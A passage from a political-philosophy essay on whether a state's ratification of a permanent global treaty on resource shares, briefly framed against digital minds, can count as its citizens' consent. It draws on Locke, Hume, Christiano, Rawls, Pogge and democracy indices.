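The governments agree that Upriver will build the dam and Downriver will pay it $1.8 billion a year. After paying, Downriver still gains $300 per person per year. Upriver spends the money on tax cuts for the 9 million people outside the valley, who gain $200 each per year. The people in the valley lose homes and farms worth $1,000 a year to each of them and get nothing in return. Their losses total $1 billion a year, so Upriver as a whole has a net gain of $800 million a year.

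If each state were a person, there would seem to be nothing to complain about. Downriver and Upriver both gain, both understood the terms, and neither threatened the other. Upriver has accepted a local injury for a larger benefit, much as a patient accepts a scar for the sake of her health.

The trouble is that the same patient bears the scar and recovers, so she can weigh one against the other, and if she judges badly she has mainly herself to blame. In Upriver, 9 million people benefit and 1 million others bear the burden. Unlike a person, who burdens himself when he promises, a state can make a promise that burdens people who objected to it. The valley's residents may have marched, petitioned and voted against the dam, but the instrument of ratification that Downriver received would contain no record of this.

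Upriver could compensate each resident with $1,100 a year. Everyone would then be financially better off, and 9 million people would still share $700 million. This would greatly improve the treaty, but some residents might not want to leave their parents' graves at any price, and paying them would not turn their refusal into agreement. On the autonomy account of consent, they would still have a complaint.

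If the valley had become independent a century earlier and its government had refused to join the treaty, the dam could not go ahead, because a state cannot lose its territory under a treaty it has not accepted. The same million people would be making the same objection to the same loss, but their objection would now be decisive. Whether their refusal counts therefore depends on where the border lies. Individual consent does not depend on borders in this way, because nobody can redraw the boundary between two people so that one of them loses the right to refuse.

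The same thing could happen globally. If every state held a referendum on the model treaty and 51 per cent of voters in each approved it, all states could ratify while 49 per cent of the world's voters opposed it. Universal ratification would show that no state had refused, but not how many people had, and they could number in the billions.

A defender could object that personal promises also burden other people. A mother who accepts a job abroad commits her children to leaving their friends. But the children must go because of her parental authority, which her promise to the employer did not create. She could not commit the family next door by the same promise. Parents also decide for children partly because children are not yet competent to decide for themselves, whereas most people in the valley are. Upriver's government may have another kind of authority, perhaps because the residents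 took part in fair elections, had access to independent courts and benefited from earlier projects that burdened others. In that case the fair procedure would bind them, and the argument would no longer depend on treating Upriver as a person.

### If states really are agents

*The state as person in international theory* (Wendt 2004) argues that states really are persons. Wendt thinks most scholars of international relations hold some version of the opposing view, on which talk of what Upriver wants is just shorthand for what its officials do. If he is right that states are persons, an objector to the analogy cannot dismiss Upriver's promise as a figure of speech.

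Wendt distinguishes three ideas of a person. A legal person has rights and duties under law, a moral person is accountable under a moral code, and a psychological person has mental attributes. Legal and moral persons depend on social recognition. Medieval courts, for example, treated animals as persons by putting them on trial, even though the animals could not understand the charges. Wendt claims that states also have one feature of psychological persons, whether or not anyone recognises it. They have intentions, meaning that they pursue goals purposefully. He does not claim that they are conscious, at least on the physicalist assumptions he adopts for most of the article.

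Part of his evidence is that explanations that appeal to state intentions work well, which would be surprising if states had no intentions. He also draws on several objections to reducing a group's intentions to those of its members. A state can keep the same aim while its whole membership changes. It can fight a war, which no individual can do alone. And a group can intend something that none of its members intends.

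Ordinary voting can produce this last, seemingly paradoxical result. In *Leviathan on trial*, Fleming (2020) illustrates it with the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen's example of a committee that admits a doctoral student whom no member would have admitted. The same can happen with a treaty. Suppose three ministers agree that their state should ratify a treaty only if it is affordable, enforceable and fair, and the cabinet takes a majority vote on each question.

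| | Affordable? | Enforceable? | Fair? | Ratify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second minister | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third minister | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cabinet, by majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each minister thinks the treaty fails one test and should be rejected. But each test has two votes in favour, so the cabinet, following its own rules, ratifies the treaty. It is reasonable to say that the state has decided to join, even though every minister who took part in the decision opposes joining.

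The example supports Wendt, but it also weakens the inference from state consent to individual consent. If a state's intentions were just the sum of its members' intentions, its consent would at least be evidence of theirs. The more independent the state's will is, the less we can infer from it about what any member wants. A defender of the treaty who argues that states are real agents therefore makes it harder to infer the nurse's consent from Kenya's.

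Wendt does not try to take that step, and he worries about his view's political implications. Many people assume that individuals are the ultimate holders of rights because states are nothing more than individuals. If states are something more, liberals will need another argument for putting individuals first. An obvious one is that even if Upriver has intentions, only the people in the valley feel the loss of a home.

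The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, whose theory Wendt discusses, holds that members of a group can be jointly committed to its aims. Each member then owes the others some cooperation and may not withdraw unilaterally, even if he does not personally share the aims. Her example is a poetry-reading group, but people usually choose to join such a group, while most people were born into their state. Joint commitment could explain why the nurse must accept Kenya's decisions if there were evidence that she had committed herself, but there is no such evidence.

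### Who acts when a state ratifies

Fleming is more sceptical than Wendt about how many states are agents. He grants that organised groups can be agents, but asks where the intentions of each kind of state come from. Company law requires companies to have a workable internal structure, but no equivalent law does this for states.

He compares a state to a boat with four rowers. If they decide together to take the right-hand branch of a river, the decision belongs to all four. If one rower forces the boat to the right, the decision is his, even though the others stay in the boat and keep rowing. A dictatorship is like the second case. Officials carry out the dictator's plans and citizens are only passengers, so the dictator is the agent. A small junta is similar. Failed states cannot form coherent intentions at all. On this account, when a dictator ratifies the model treaty, international law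 attributes the act to the state, but morally the decision is the dictator's alone.

Fleming follows the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith in holding that a democratic state is an agent, but only if "the state" means its officials. Voters act together only when they choose a government every few years, and the government then acts. Some authoritarian states with large bureaucracies that help to form policy are agents in the same sense. So even in a democracy, the agent that ratifies a treaty does not include the nurse unless she is also an official.

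Critics could reply that this account draws the boundary of the state too tightly. The political theorist Anna Stilz, whom Fleming discusses, argues that citizens who democratically authorise a state are members of it and share liability for what it does. This disagreement matters for blame but less for treaties, because Stilz, too, connects the citizen to the act through democratic authorisation. A state that lacks this authorisation does not gain it by being an agent. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane make a similar point, among other reasons, for rejecting state consent as a sufficient test of legitimacy.

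Fleming's positive account of state responsibility might seem more helpful, because it explains how a state can owe something even if its citizens did nothing wrong. In his article, he opposes criminal punishment of states and argues that they should instead make reparation by apologising, compensating victims and reforming their institutions. Holding only individuals responsible would often leave victims without enough compensation. In 1979 an Air New Zealand flight crashed into Mount Erebus, killing 257 people. An inquiry mainly blamed poor organisation in the company, where several employees had made errors that none of them could have expected to end in disaster. The company could pay compensation that no individual could fairly be made to pay. Similarly, a state outlives its officials and has far more money than they do.

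Fleming's argument gives Kenya's next government a good reason to honour the debts and treaties of the last one, and it may justify asking taxpayers to contribute. But it concerns what the state owes after it has acted, not whether the citizens authorised the act. Taxpayers can owe a share of the compensation for a war they all opposed, and paying it doesn't mean they consented to the war. Fleming also stresses that compensation need not be harsh, since a payment that is small relative to a state's budget hurts no one, but this doesn't apply to a permanent division of all resources.

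He also considers whether holding a badly organised state responsible might push it to become a proper agent. The early United States could not service its debts as a loose confederation, which gave it a reason to build a stronger central government. A universal treaty could conceivably have a similar effect on weak states. But better institutions built after ratification would not show that anyone had authorised the ratification.

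A company can bind itself without having this authority. It can sign a contract in its own name, and it must pay damages from its own assets if it breaks that contract. But it cannot pledge its shareholders' houses without their agreement, even though they own the company and may have elected its directors. Similarly, Kenya can promise to change its customs rules or pay money from its treasury. If the nurse has a claim to some of the world's resources simply as a human being, it is much less clear that Kenya can give up that claim for her. A person can transfer only the rights she holds, and presumably the same is true of a state.

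The treaty's defender could answer that states hold such claims in trust for their people. This is more promising, but trustees also need authority, and they must use it for the benefit of the people they represent. Unlike a company dealing with its shareholders, a state can tax its citizens or move them out of a valley, so a treaty can affect the nurse in practice even if she never agreed to it. Whether this is legitimate depends on what entitles Kenya's government to rule her, and the most obvious answer is that Kenyans elected it.

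## What elected governments can consent to for their citizens

Suppose that Kenya's president, having won a free election, ratifies the model treaty. The treaty's defender can then argue that Kenyans agreed to live under a common government and chose the people who run it, and that those people made a promise to other countries on their behalf. This is the best case for inferring individual consent from state consent. If the inference fails here, it is unlikely to work for unelected governments.

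### Did citizens consent to their states?

Locke gave the classic account of the first step in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Free people each agree to form a community, and by joining they also agree to let the majority decide, because a group that needed unanimity for everything could hardly act. The majority then sets up a government, whose powers include making war, peace and alliances. Locke called this the federative power and thought its holders needed a good deal of discretion, since nobody can write laws in advance for the behaviour of foreigners. On this account, Kenya's treaty binds the nurse because she herself agreed to join the community.

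Locke recognised two kinds of consent. Express consent is an open declaration, such as the oath an immigrant swears on becoming a citizen, and most people born in a country never make one. Everyone else consents tacitly, which for Locke can mean owning land, taking lodgings for a week or merely travelling on the highway. By that standard, a tourist who spends a week in Nairobi has consented as surely as the nurse has. Nobody would say that the tourist had authorised Kenya to give up his share of the world's resources, so it is hard to see how the same behaviour could show that the nurse had. Locke seems to have seen part of the difficulty, since he held that tacit consent obliges people to obey the laws while they are in the country but does not make them members of the society.

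David Hume attacked the whole idea in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice about leaving his country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not accept the captain's authority by staying on board when the alternative is to jump into the sea. Hume also pointed out that people can consent only to something they think is up to them, and most people think they owe allegiance simply because of where they were born. The nurse has better prospects of leaving than the peasant, since foreign hospitals recruit nurses. But she has probably never thought that accepting Kenya's authority was up to her.

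Silence can be genuine consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons imagines a chairman who tells his board that he will move the next meeting unless someone objects. Members who say nothing have agreed, because they knew he was asking for their consent, had a definite time in which to object, and could have objected easily and with little harm to themselves. States hardly ever put their citizens in this position. Simmons concludes that few citizens have consented to their state, the exceptions being mainly people such as naturalised immigrants. He also rejects several other proposed grounds for a general duty to obey one's own state, though he thinks people usually have separate moral reasons to do much of what the law requires. Many philosophers resist that wider conclusion, but mostly by basing the state's authority on something other than consent, which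 doesn't help an argument that requires individual citizens to have agreed.

Perhaps citizens consent by voting. Herbert Spencer mocked this idea in *Social Statics* (1851). On this view, a man consents if he votes for the winner, if he votes for the loser, because he took part, and if he stays at home, because he didn't protest. If people consent whatever they do, the word has no meaning. Peter Singer's *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973) gives a more careful version. Someone who keeps accepting drinks from friends who take turns paying ought to buy a round, even if he never privately meant to. Similarly, people who vote lead others to expect that they will accept the result. This is plausible, but Singer calls it only "quasi-consent", and it covers only voters.

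### What an election gives a government

Imagine 100 residents of an ordinary democracy.

| Residents | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| May vote | 75 |
| Do vote (60% of those who may) | 45 |
| Vote for the winning side (52% of voters) | about 23 |
| Vote on the treaty itself | 0 |

In a hypothetical country of 100 residents, about 23 voted for the government that ratifies the treaty, 22 voted for somebody else, 30 could have voted but did not, and the other 25 are mostly children and foreign nationals. The winner's share is lower in Kenya, where William Ruto won the presidency in 2022 with about 7.2 million votes, just over half of those cast. Kenya has more than 50 million people, so he received roughly 14 votes for every 100 residents.

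Most people did not choose the government, but that does not show that it lacks authority over them. Elections are better understood as a way of making shared decisions rather than as a way of collecting consent. The 100 residents disagree about taxes, schools and treaties, and on many of these questions they need one decision for everybody. If each of them had a veto, one person who liked existing arrangements could overrule 99 who wanted to change them. Majority voting gives nobody that power. For this reason, Besson and Martí (2023), in *From Equal State Consent to Equal Public Participation in International Organizations*, regard individual consent, in the sense of a veto, as irrelevant to whether a domestic law is democratically legitimate.

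Losing voters then have a reason to comply that does not depend on liking the result. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, Christiano (2016) argues that people publicly treat their fellow citizens as equals by obeying a democratic decision. A loser who disobeys because she thinks the majority was wrong gives her own judgment more weight than theirs. He calls the resulting duties "content-independent" in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015), and illustrates the idea with a promise to meet someone for lunch. The person who promised has to turn up because she promised, whether or not lunch was a good idea.

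If Christiano is right, an election can give a government a mandate from all 100 residents, or at least from the 75 who were entitled to vote. But this mandate means only that a fair procedure binds them, even though the losers have not agreed to the result.

The mandate also has a limited scope, although the limit is hard to state. Voters can reasonably be said to authorise a government to settle the kinds of question that governments normally settle, subject to their verdict at the next election. This includes questions that were not put to them. Governments elected in 2019 soon had to decide whether to close schools in a pandemic that no party had mentioned, and few people thought they needed a new election first. A treaty on refrigerants falls well within this mandate, but the model treaty probably does not, and because its terms are permanent, voters could not undo it at the next election.

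If a party campaigned on the model treaty and won, its claim to have the voters' consent would be somewhat stronger, because they would at least have had notice. But voters choose between bundles of policies. Suppose 55 of every 100 voters back the party, 20 because of its treaty and 35 because of its plans for hospitals, despite disliking the treaty. The 45 who vote for other parties dislike it too. The party wins fairly on a manifesto that includes the treaty, although 80 per cent of voters oppose the treaty.

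Children had no vote, so the argument from equal participation cannot directly explain why a decision binds them. In Kenya, more than two in five residents are under 18. The usual answer is that adults decide for children as guardians, and that the children can change the law once they are old enough to vote. This answer works fairly well for laws that a later parliament can repeal. But Locke denied that a father's promise could bind his son once the son had grown up, and it would be odd for a parliament to have greater authority over other people's children. Guardians must also act for the benefit of those in their care, so this defence of the treaty depends on whether its terms are good for children.

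Losing an election is easier to accept for people who will probably be in the majority on another issue or in another year, but some adults can vote and never win. The million people in Upriver's valley may lose every vote about the valley by nine to one, and if the same coalition also defeats them on roads, schools and land, equal votes have given them very little. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that everyone has an equal interest in using public spaces, so everyone should normally have an equal say in the rules for them. But he thinks it right to depart from equal votes where able-bodied majorities have persistently misjudged what equal access requires, and have left disabled people feeling that others do not recognise them as moral equals. In such cases, equal votes have failed by the standard that was supposed to justify them. A government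 may still have authority over a permanent minority on many matters, but it has a weak claim to speak for them when it gives away something they value.

### From the ballot to the treaty

Even a government with a good mandate negotiates through delegates. Voters choose a president or a parliament, ministers set a policy, and civil servants turn the policy into instructions for a delegation. The delegation bargains with nearly two hundred others over a text that none of them would have written alone. After ratification, officials may spend decades interpreting the text.

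Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane regard the weakening of citizens' influence through delegation as a serious problem for any theory that derives legitimacy from the consent of democratic states. A modern state cannot work unless its officials have discretion, and it is not enough to say that the public has agreed in general to whatever they do. One can trace the delegation from citizen to official at every step, but the citizen's influence eventually becomes nominal.

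As a crude calculation, suppose there are five steps, and at each one the agent does what the previous person wanted on nine questions out of ten. If the errors are independent and never cancel out, the final text matches the voter's wishes on about 59 per cent of questions (0.9⁵). Real agents may do better, since ministers can recall a delegation and parliaments can dismiss ministers, or worse, since diplomats care about their relations with other diplomats and few voters follow the talks. An agent can still have authority to bind someone without following that person's wishes, as when a lawyer with a valid power of attorney binds a client who dislikes the result. But the client knows who the lawyer is and can usually dismiss him, whereas the nurse probably could not name anyone in Kenya's delegation.

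Locke argued that a legislature may not pass its lawmaking power further down the chain, because it holds that power as a delegate of the people. Few modern democracies follow him strictly, since their parliaments let ministers and agencies make many rules. But parliament can take those powers back, which it could not do under the model treaty. *Consent as a Guarantee of the Democratic Legitimacy of International Law* (2023) is more sceptical about the chain as a whole, describing most representation as a formality that lets governments justify law as if it came from the general will.

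International law tends to strengthen the executive against the other branches. Swaine, in *International Foreign Relations Law*, notes that the Vienna Convention largely lets a state's representatives judge whether the state has followed its own constitution, even if the constitution deliberately divides that authority. Somalia's parliament rejected one of the country's agreements with Kenya, and presumably many Somalis thought their representatives had refused it. But in 2017 the International Court of Justice gave the rejection little weight, because Somalia's prime minister had not questioned the agreement's validity in later dealings.

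#### Approval by parliament

One remedy is to require parliament's approval before ratification. According to Swaine, constitutions began to do this by the middle of the nineteenth century, and the practice has spread. In *International Law in National Legal Systems*, Verdier and Versteeg (2015) collected the rules of 101 countries from 1815 to 2013 and found that states had steadily expanded the categories of treaty that need a legislature's prior approval. In a later survey, *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal*, they found that several countries now restrict the executive's power to leave treaties without parliament, and that courts in many countries can review a treaty before ratification. Kenya, for example, passed a law in 2012 that sends most treaties to the National Assembly.

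These rules make it harder for a president to commit a country on a whim, but they are poor evidence that its people have authorised anything. In Verdier and Versteeg's data, the correlation between being a democracy and requiring legislative approval is only 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Autocracies also have legislatures that approve treaties, much as they hold elections, but a legislature can pass on only the authority it already has. Cope, Verdier and Versteeg (2021), in *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law*, extended the data to 108 countries and found that most states' rules reflect their legal origins and colonial past, which explains much of the weak correlation. Few states seem to have designed their rules to entrench democracy.

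The approval requirement can also be weak in established democracies. Since 2010, British governments have had to lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The House of Commons can block ratification by voting against it, but the government may go ahead if no vote is arranged. Cope and colleagues count the United Kingdom among the countries with a binding approval requirement but admit that it is a borderline case. Parliaments that do vote usually have to accept or reject a finished text, so a member who likes most of the model treaty but thinks the human share is too small cannot simply amend it.

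#### Asking the voters directly

A referendum removes most of the chain between citizens and the state's consent. Switzerland, which had stayed out of the United Nations for more than half a century, put membership to its voters on 3 March 2002. The proposal needed a majority of both voters and cantons, the country's regional units. About 54.6 per cent of voters said yes on a turnout of 58 per cent, and the cantons approved by 12 to 11, so it would have failed if a single full canton had switched sides. In 1986, about three quarters of voters had rejected membership.

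Switzerland's referendum on joining the UN provides about as good evidence that a people has accepted a treaty as any national procedure can. The Swiss had years of public argument, could read the UN Charter, and knew that a no vote would keep the country out, because an earlier one had. Yet only about 1.5 million people voted yes in a country of some 7.3 million, or around 20% of residents. That is a slightly smaller share than chose the government in the imaginary democracy, but the Swiss result is stronger evidence because people voted on the treaty commitment itself. The result gives the losing side a good reason to accept membership, but the more than 1.2 million people who voted no did not agree to it.

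#### What publics want from global agreements

Most treaties never go to a referendum, so surveys are the main evidence of whether governments' positions match public opinion. Andre and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, drew on interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Some 89 per cent said that their national government should do more to fight global warming, and 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to help fight it. Almost all of these countries had joined the Paris Agreement, so a government can evidently ratify a treaty while many of its citizens remain dissatisfied with its policy on the issue.

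*Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (2025), a study of redistribution, is closer to the subject of the model treaty. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch surveyed 8,000 people in France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They described a global carbon price that would fund an equal payment to people everywhere, and told respondents that the average person in their country would lose money. About three quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans supported it, though none of the five governments was promoting such a scheme.

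These gaps suggest that a government's position on a global agreement is an unreliable guide to what its citizens want, even in a democracy. But neither survey measures how closely each government's treaty decisions follow public opinion, and respondents were reacting to ideas that had not yet faced organised opposition. Support might fall sharply in a real campaign, or it could rise, as it did in Switzerland. If the Swiss government had ignored the polls and joined the UN in 1986, its decision would have matched public opinion in 2002, but it would be strange to say that the Swiss had therefore consented in 1986.

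### Fair agreements between democracies

Christiano believes that state consent can have democratic authority, provided the states and their negotiations meet demanding conditions. He starts from the cosmopolitan view that states matter because of what they do for individuals. States are by far the best institutions we have for holding power accountable to ordinary people. When a reasonably democratic state negotiates, its citizens help determine its position and so have an indirect say in the resulting law.

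Christiano uses China and Vietnam to illustrate a problem with letting the whole world vote. If the two countries made joint decisions by a majority of their combined populations, every person would have an equal vote, but Vietnam, with around a fourteenth of China's population, could lose control of the legal and political system its people had built. Giving the two countries equal weight would protect Vietnam somewhat better, but a Vietnamese vote would then count for many times as much as a Chinese one. Requiring each country's consent avoids subjecting either to rules that do not fit its institutions. Christiano also values the freedom to join and leave agreements because nobody yet knows the best way to reduce poverty or slow climate change, and states can learn from trying different methods. The model treaty would give up that advantage by forbidding withdrawal.

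Consent between states must satisfy more than the Vienna Convention's rules on force and fraud, since a powerful country can badly exploit a weak one without using either. Christiano asks for something like equal bargaining power, or power in proportion to each side's population and stake in the outcome. He has in mind complaints that rich countries used hard bargaining against poor ones during the creation of the World Trade Organization. He admits that nobody can fully achieve such equality while wealth is so unequal, but thinks that open conferences and coalitions of poorer states can help. Besson similarly requires that democratic states' consent be free, fair and informed. By this standard, if Kenya ratified the model treaty because it feared the consequences of offending the countries that owned most of the data centres, its consent would be legally valid but would be little evidence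 that the agreement was fair.

Lefkowitz, like Christiano, opposes a world parliament, but he thinks Christiano has missed the main reason to oppose it. He argues that if people in different countries can treat each other justly by not interfering with one another, they have no duty to live under common rules and may choose whether to make further agreements. Christiano replies that some aims, including peace, the relief of severe poverty and the avoidance of environmental disaster, are morally mandatory and need cooperation. He would therefore let a state refuse an agreement to pursue them only in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It is unclear whether protecting humans' share of resources from digital minds is one of these aims. If it is not, even Christiano's theory gives states no special duty to agree on it.

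Lefkowitz's objections about representation matter more for the nurse. Citizens may know so little about international law, and take so little responsibility for it, that it does not really treat them as equals even when every government involved is democratic. Governments may also represent only the views of their country's majority in negotiations. If 30 per cent of people in every democracy opposed the model treaty, they would hold about 30 per cent of the seats in a world assembly elected by proportional representation, but might not have a single delegation at a conference of governments. Besson and Martí describe a related distortion. The world's most vulnerable people are a majority of humanity, but they live mostly in a few populous countries, so only a minority of states represent them.

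Lefkowitz thinks such law may still have authority. He relies on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate if people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by using their own judgment, and if acting correctly on the matter is more important than deciding for oneself. National politicians know little about foreigners and have strong incentives to favour their own voters. Lefkowitz argues that international rules that correct some of this bias could therefore deserve obedience, even if their makers were neither democratic nor party to a free and fair agreement.

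Christiano accepts that good results can support some authority, but considers it weaker and more tenuous than democratic authority. He adapts Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist. In Christiano's version, the Nazis ask George, who secretly opposes them, to run a weapons factory. He is less capable than the committed Nazi who would otherwise get the job, so he slows production by accepting it and treating his orders as binding. George acts better by his own reasons if he defers to the Nazis, but they plainly have no legitimate authority over him. Lefkowitz could answer that people living under a deeply unjust regime have no reason to trust its judgment about justice, and that George doesn't trust the Nazis' judgment.

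Raz's second condition is at least as big a problem for the treaty's defender. A treaty on refrigerants meets it easily, but whether to give up a claim to a share of the world's resources seems much more like a decision that the nurse, or people who answer to her, should make. Christiano's theory fits this view better than Lefkowitz's does, but under it only states that are highly representative of their people have a mandate.

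## Whether unelected governments can consent for the people they rule

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 74 per cent of humanity, about 6 billion people, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025. If autocratic governments cannot consent for the people they rule, even a treaty ratified by every state has a mandate from only a minority of humanity.

### How many people this concerns

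The estimate comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on the judgments of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. V-Dem sorts countries into four types.

| Type | Main features | Share of humanity | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections; courts and a legislature that restrain the executive; protected civil liberties | 7% | 0.6 billion |
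| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections; satisfactory suffrage and freedom of expression and association | 19% | 1.6 billion |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for the executive, but too little freedom or fairness | 46% | 3.8 billion |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 28% | 2.3 billion |

Strictly speaking, only closed autocracies, such as China and Saudi Arabia, have unelected governments. But an election gives a government little authority if voters had no real choice. In Egypt's 2025 parliamentary elections, officials struck every list except the president's from the party-list part of the ballot, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026). In Tanzania the same year, the authorities excluded opposition candidates, and at least 1,000 people died in violence against protesters. Losers in a fair election have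 a reason to comply because the procedure treated them as equals, which these elections did not do. So it makes sense to treat autocracies that hold such elections as unelected here too. The boundary between autocracy and democracy is blurred, however. V-Dem calls Kenya an electoral democracy, but the margin of error is wide enough that it could be an autocracy.

Freedom House, which rates people's rights and liberties, puts 40 per cent of humanity in Not Free countries, 39 per cent in Partly Free ones and 21 per cent in Free ones. Much of its disagreement with V-Dem is about India, which has around 18 per cent of the world's people. V-Dem considers India an electoral autocracy, while Freedom House rates it Partly Free. If V-Dem counted India as a democracy, its figure for the share of people living under autocracy would fall to about 56 per cent, close to the 55 per cent that the research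 company EIU counts under authoritarian and "hybrid" regimes in its Democracy Index for 2025.

Fairly elected governments therefore speak for between a fifth of humanity (people in Free countries) and three fifths (everyone outside Not Free countries). V-Dem estimates that the share of humanity living in democracies fell from half in 2005 to about a quarter in 2025, so the date of a treaty also matters. A permanent treaty would preserve whatever mandates governments had on the day it took effect.

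### Representation without elections

John Rawls gave the best-known argument that a government can deserve respect as its people's representative without winning free elections. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined a Muslim country, Kazanistan, as an example of what he called a "decent" people. Kazanistan reserves its highest offices for Muslims but tolerates other religions. It has no aggressive aims towards its neighbours, it respects basic human rights, and its judges and officials sincerely believe that the law serves the common good.

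Kazanistan has what Rawls called a consultation hierarchy. Everyone belongs to a group represented by a body, and the government consults these bodies before important decisions. Members may dissent, and officials must take their objections seriously and explain their answer. Dissenters who find the answer inadequate may protest again, as long as they say why. Each body must include some of the group's own members. Where a group such as women has suffered abuses, Rawls suggested that one remedy might be to draw a majority of its body from people whose rights had been violated.

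This consultation could do more for the nurse than a Kenyan election. If Kazanistan were considering the model treaty, her group would have debated the text and the government would have had to answer the group's objections, whereas Kenyan voters might never have heard of the treaty. But the consulted groups can only advise, and the rulers may go ahead however many groups object. A nurse who disagreed with her own group's leaders would have even less influence. If a fair hearing is enough to bind people, a decent government might have a mandate for ordinary laws, but it is hard to see how a hearing could authorise a permanent transfer that most of those heard had opposed.

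Rawls also had a different purpose, because his advice, like Walzer's presumption of "fit", is for foreigners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* describes his writings on the law of peoples as extending his theory to liberal foreign policy. He asked how liberal countries should treat countries like Kazanistan, and answered that they should treat them as equals. Macedo, in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, quotes him as saying that a people with a sincere nonliberal idea of justice can reasonably expect this, even if its own members are not fully equal.

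Rawls derived principles of justice by imagining what representatives would agree to in fair conditions. In *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge objects that each representative speaks for an individual person in the domestic version but for a whole people in the international one. A woman in Kazanistan who thinks her society treats women unjustly has nobody to raise her complaint in the international agreement. Even if peoples are the right parties to an agreement about foreign policy, as a defender could argue, their agreement cannot be evidence that every individual accepted its terms.

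Few real autocracies resemble Kazanistan. Saudi Arabia has a Consultative Assembly, but the king appoints all 150 of its members. Rawls used the term "benevolent absolutism" for states that respect human rights but give their members no meaningful part in political decisions, and he denied that such states were well ordered. So his theory supports a limited mandate for a kind of government that may not exist, and it doesn't support any mandate for most of the governments that would ratify the treaty.

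Andrew Rehfeld wanted to explain representation as it actually occurs, including when it is undemocratic. Saudi Arabia's ambassador represents Saudi Arabia at the United Nations, and a theory limited to elected representatives could not explain this. In *Towards a General Theory of Political Representation* (2006), Rehfeld argues that someone represents a group when the relevant audience judges, by its own rules, that he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises his view the same way. The relevant audience is whoever needs a representative for the task at hand. For a ratification, that means other governments and the UN officials who receive the documents. Roughly, they accept whichever government has effective control, subject to recognition.

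This explains how one side could speak for Myanmar in New York and the other in The Hague, because they were dealing with different audiences. But Rehfeld deliberately separated the fact of representation from its legitimacy. Suppose the leader of a prison riot negotiates with the police, who treat him as the prisoners' spokesman. He represents the prisoners in Rehfeld's sense even if most of them are hiding from him in their cells. The theory explains who can deliver Kenya's ratification, but it doesn't give them a mandate from the people they represent or any duties towards those people, and the nurse isn't even part of the audience.

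A third account does impose duties. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or guardian, holds power over another person's affairs and must use it on that person's behalf. *The Internal Morality of International Law* (Fox-Decent and Criddle, 2018) argues that states are fiduciaries, and that international law authorises them to hold public power only if they use it in the name of, or on behalf of, everyone subject to it.

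A policy passes the test if one can understand it as done on behalf of the people it affects. Torture and genocide fail, because nobody could inflict them on behalf of the victims. A law that requires health warnings on cigarette packets passes because a government can justify it publicly, even though it limits a company's freedom of expression. Fox-Decent and Criddle add that governments must resist corruption, treat like cases alike and give due regard to people's legitimate interests.

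Fox-Decent and Criddle oppose domination as well as abuse, and they define domination as being subject to another's arbitrary will. By this definition, a dictator whom nobody can remove or overrule dominates his subjects even if he never misuses his power.

The comparison with guardians also shows why this kind of authority is not consent. A court-appointed guardian can sell some of an orphan's shares to pay her school fees, and the sale binds her although she agreed to nothing. We accept this because she is too young to decide, but most adults in Saudi Arabia or China are old enough to decide for themselves, and no court found them incompetent before their governments took charge. Fox-Decent and Criddle base the state's authority on international law, and they say that meeting their standards is not enough to create a legal obligation. So the theory gives rulers a role with duties, but it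 is better at showing what they may not sign than at showing that the population agreed to what they did sign. William & Mary Law School's *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, a summary of the book in which Fox-Decent and Criddle developed the theory, notes that some duties, such as the ban on torture, bind states whether or not they consent.

The theory could limit the model treaty considerably. In their discussion of refugees, Fox-Decent and Criddle treat states as joint stewards of the earth's surface. They argue that if an exile had nowhere she could lawfully go, nobody could claim that the world had been divided into territories on humanity's behalf. A permanent division of resources would presumably have to meet the same standard and be defensible to the people who got least from it.

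### Selling what belongs to someone else

Pogge mainly objects that other countries let unelected rulers dispose of things the rulers do not own. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he compares these rulers to a gang that overpowers the guards at a warehouse. The gang can sell the goods, but the buyer does not become their owner. If a gang overpowers a government and sells the country's oil, however, foreign courts treat the buyer as the rightful owner. Pogge calls this power to transfer ownership the international resource privilege. The international borrowing privilege lets the same gang take out loans that the country must repay after the gang has gone. In later work he adds a treaty privilege, the power to bind the population by treaty.

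Pogge thinks these privileges also help to keep bad rulers in power, because oil money and loans pay for soldiers, and the prospect of controlling that money encourages the next coup. The evidence on oil is mixed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that dependence on oil exports was associated with less democracy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. The moral complaint does not depend on this evidence, since the gang has no right to sell the goods whether or not the sale encourages other gangs.

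The treaty privilege would be unusually valuable under the model treaty because the treaty needs every state to ratify it. Each ruler could hold out for concessions, and the last few might get very large ones. If another government secretly paid a ruler to sign, his state could later invoke corruption under the Vienna Convention to invalidate its consent. But the Convention doesn't prevent a ruler from openly trading his ratification for aid, weapons or data centres that strengthen his rule.

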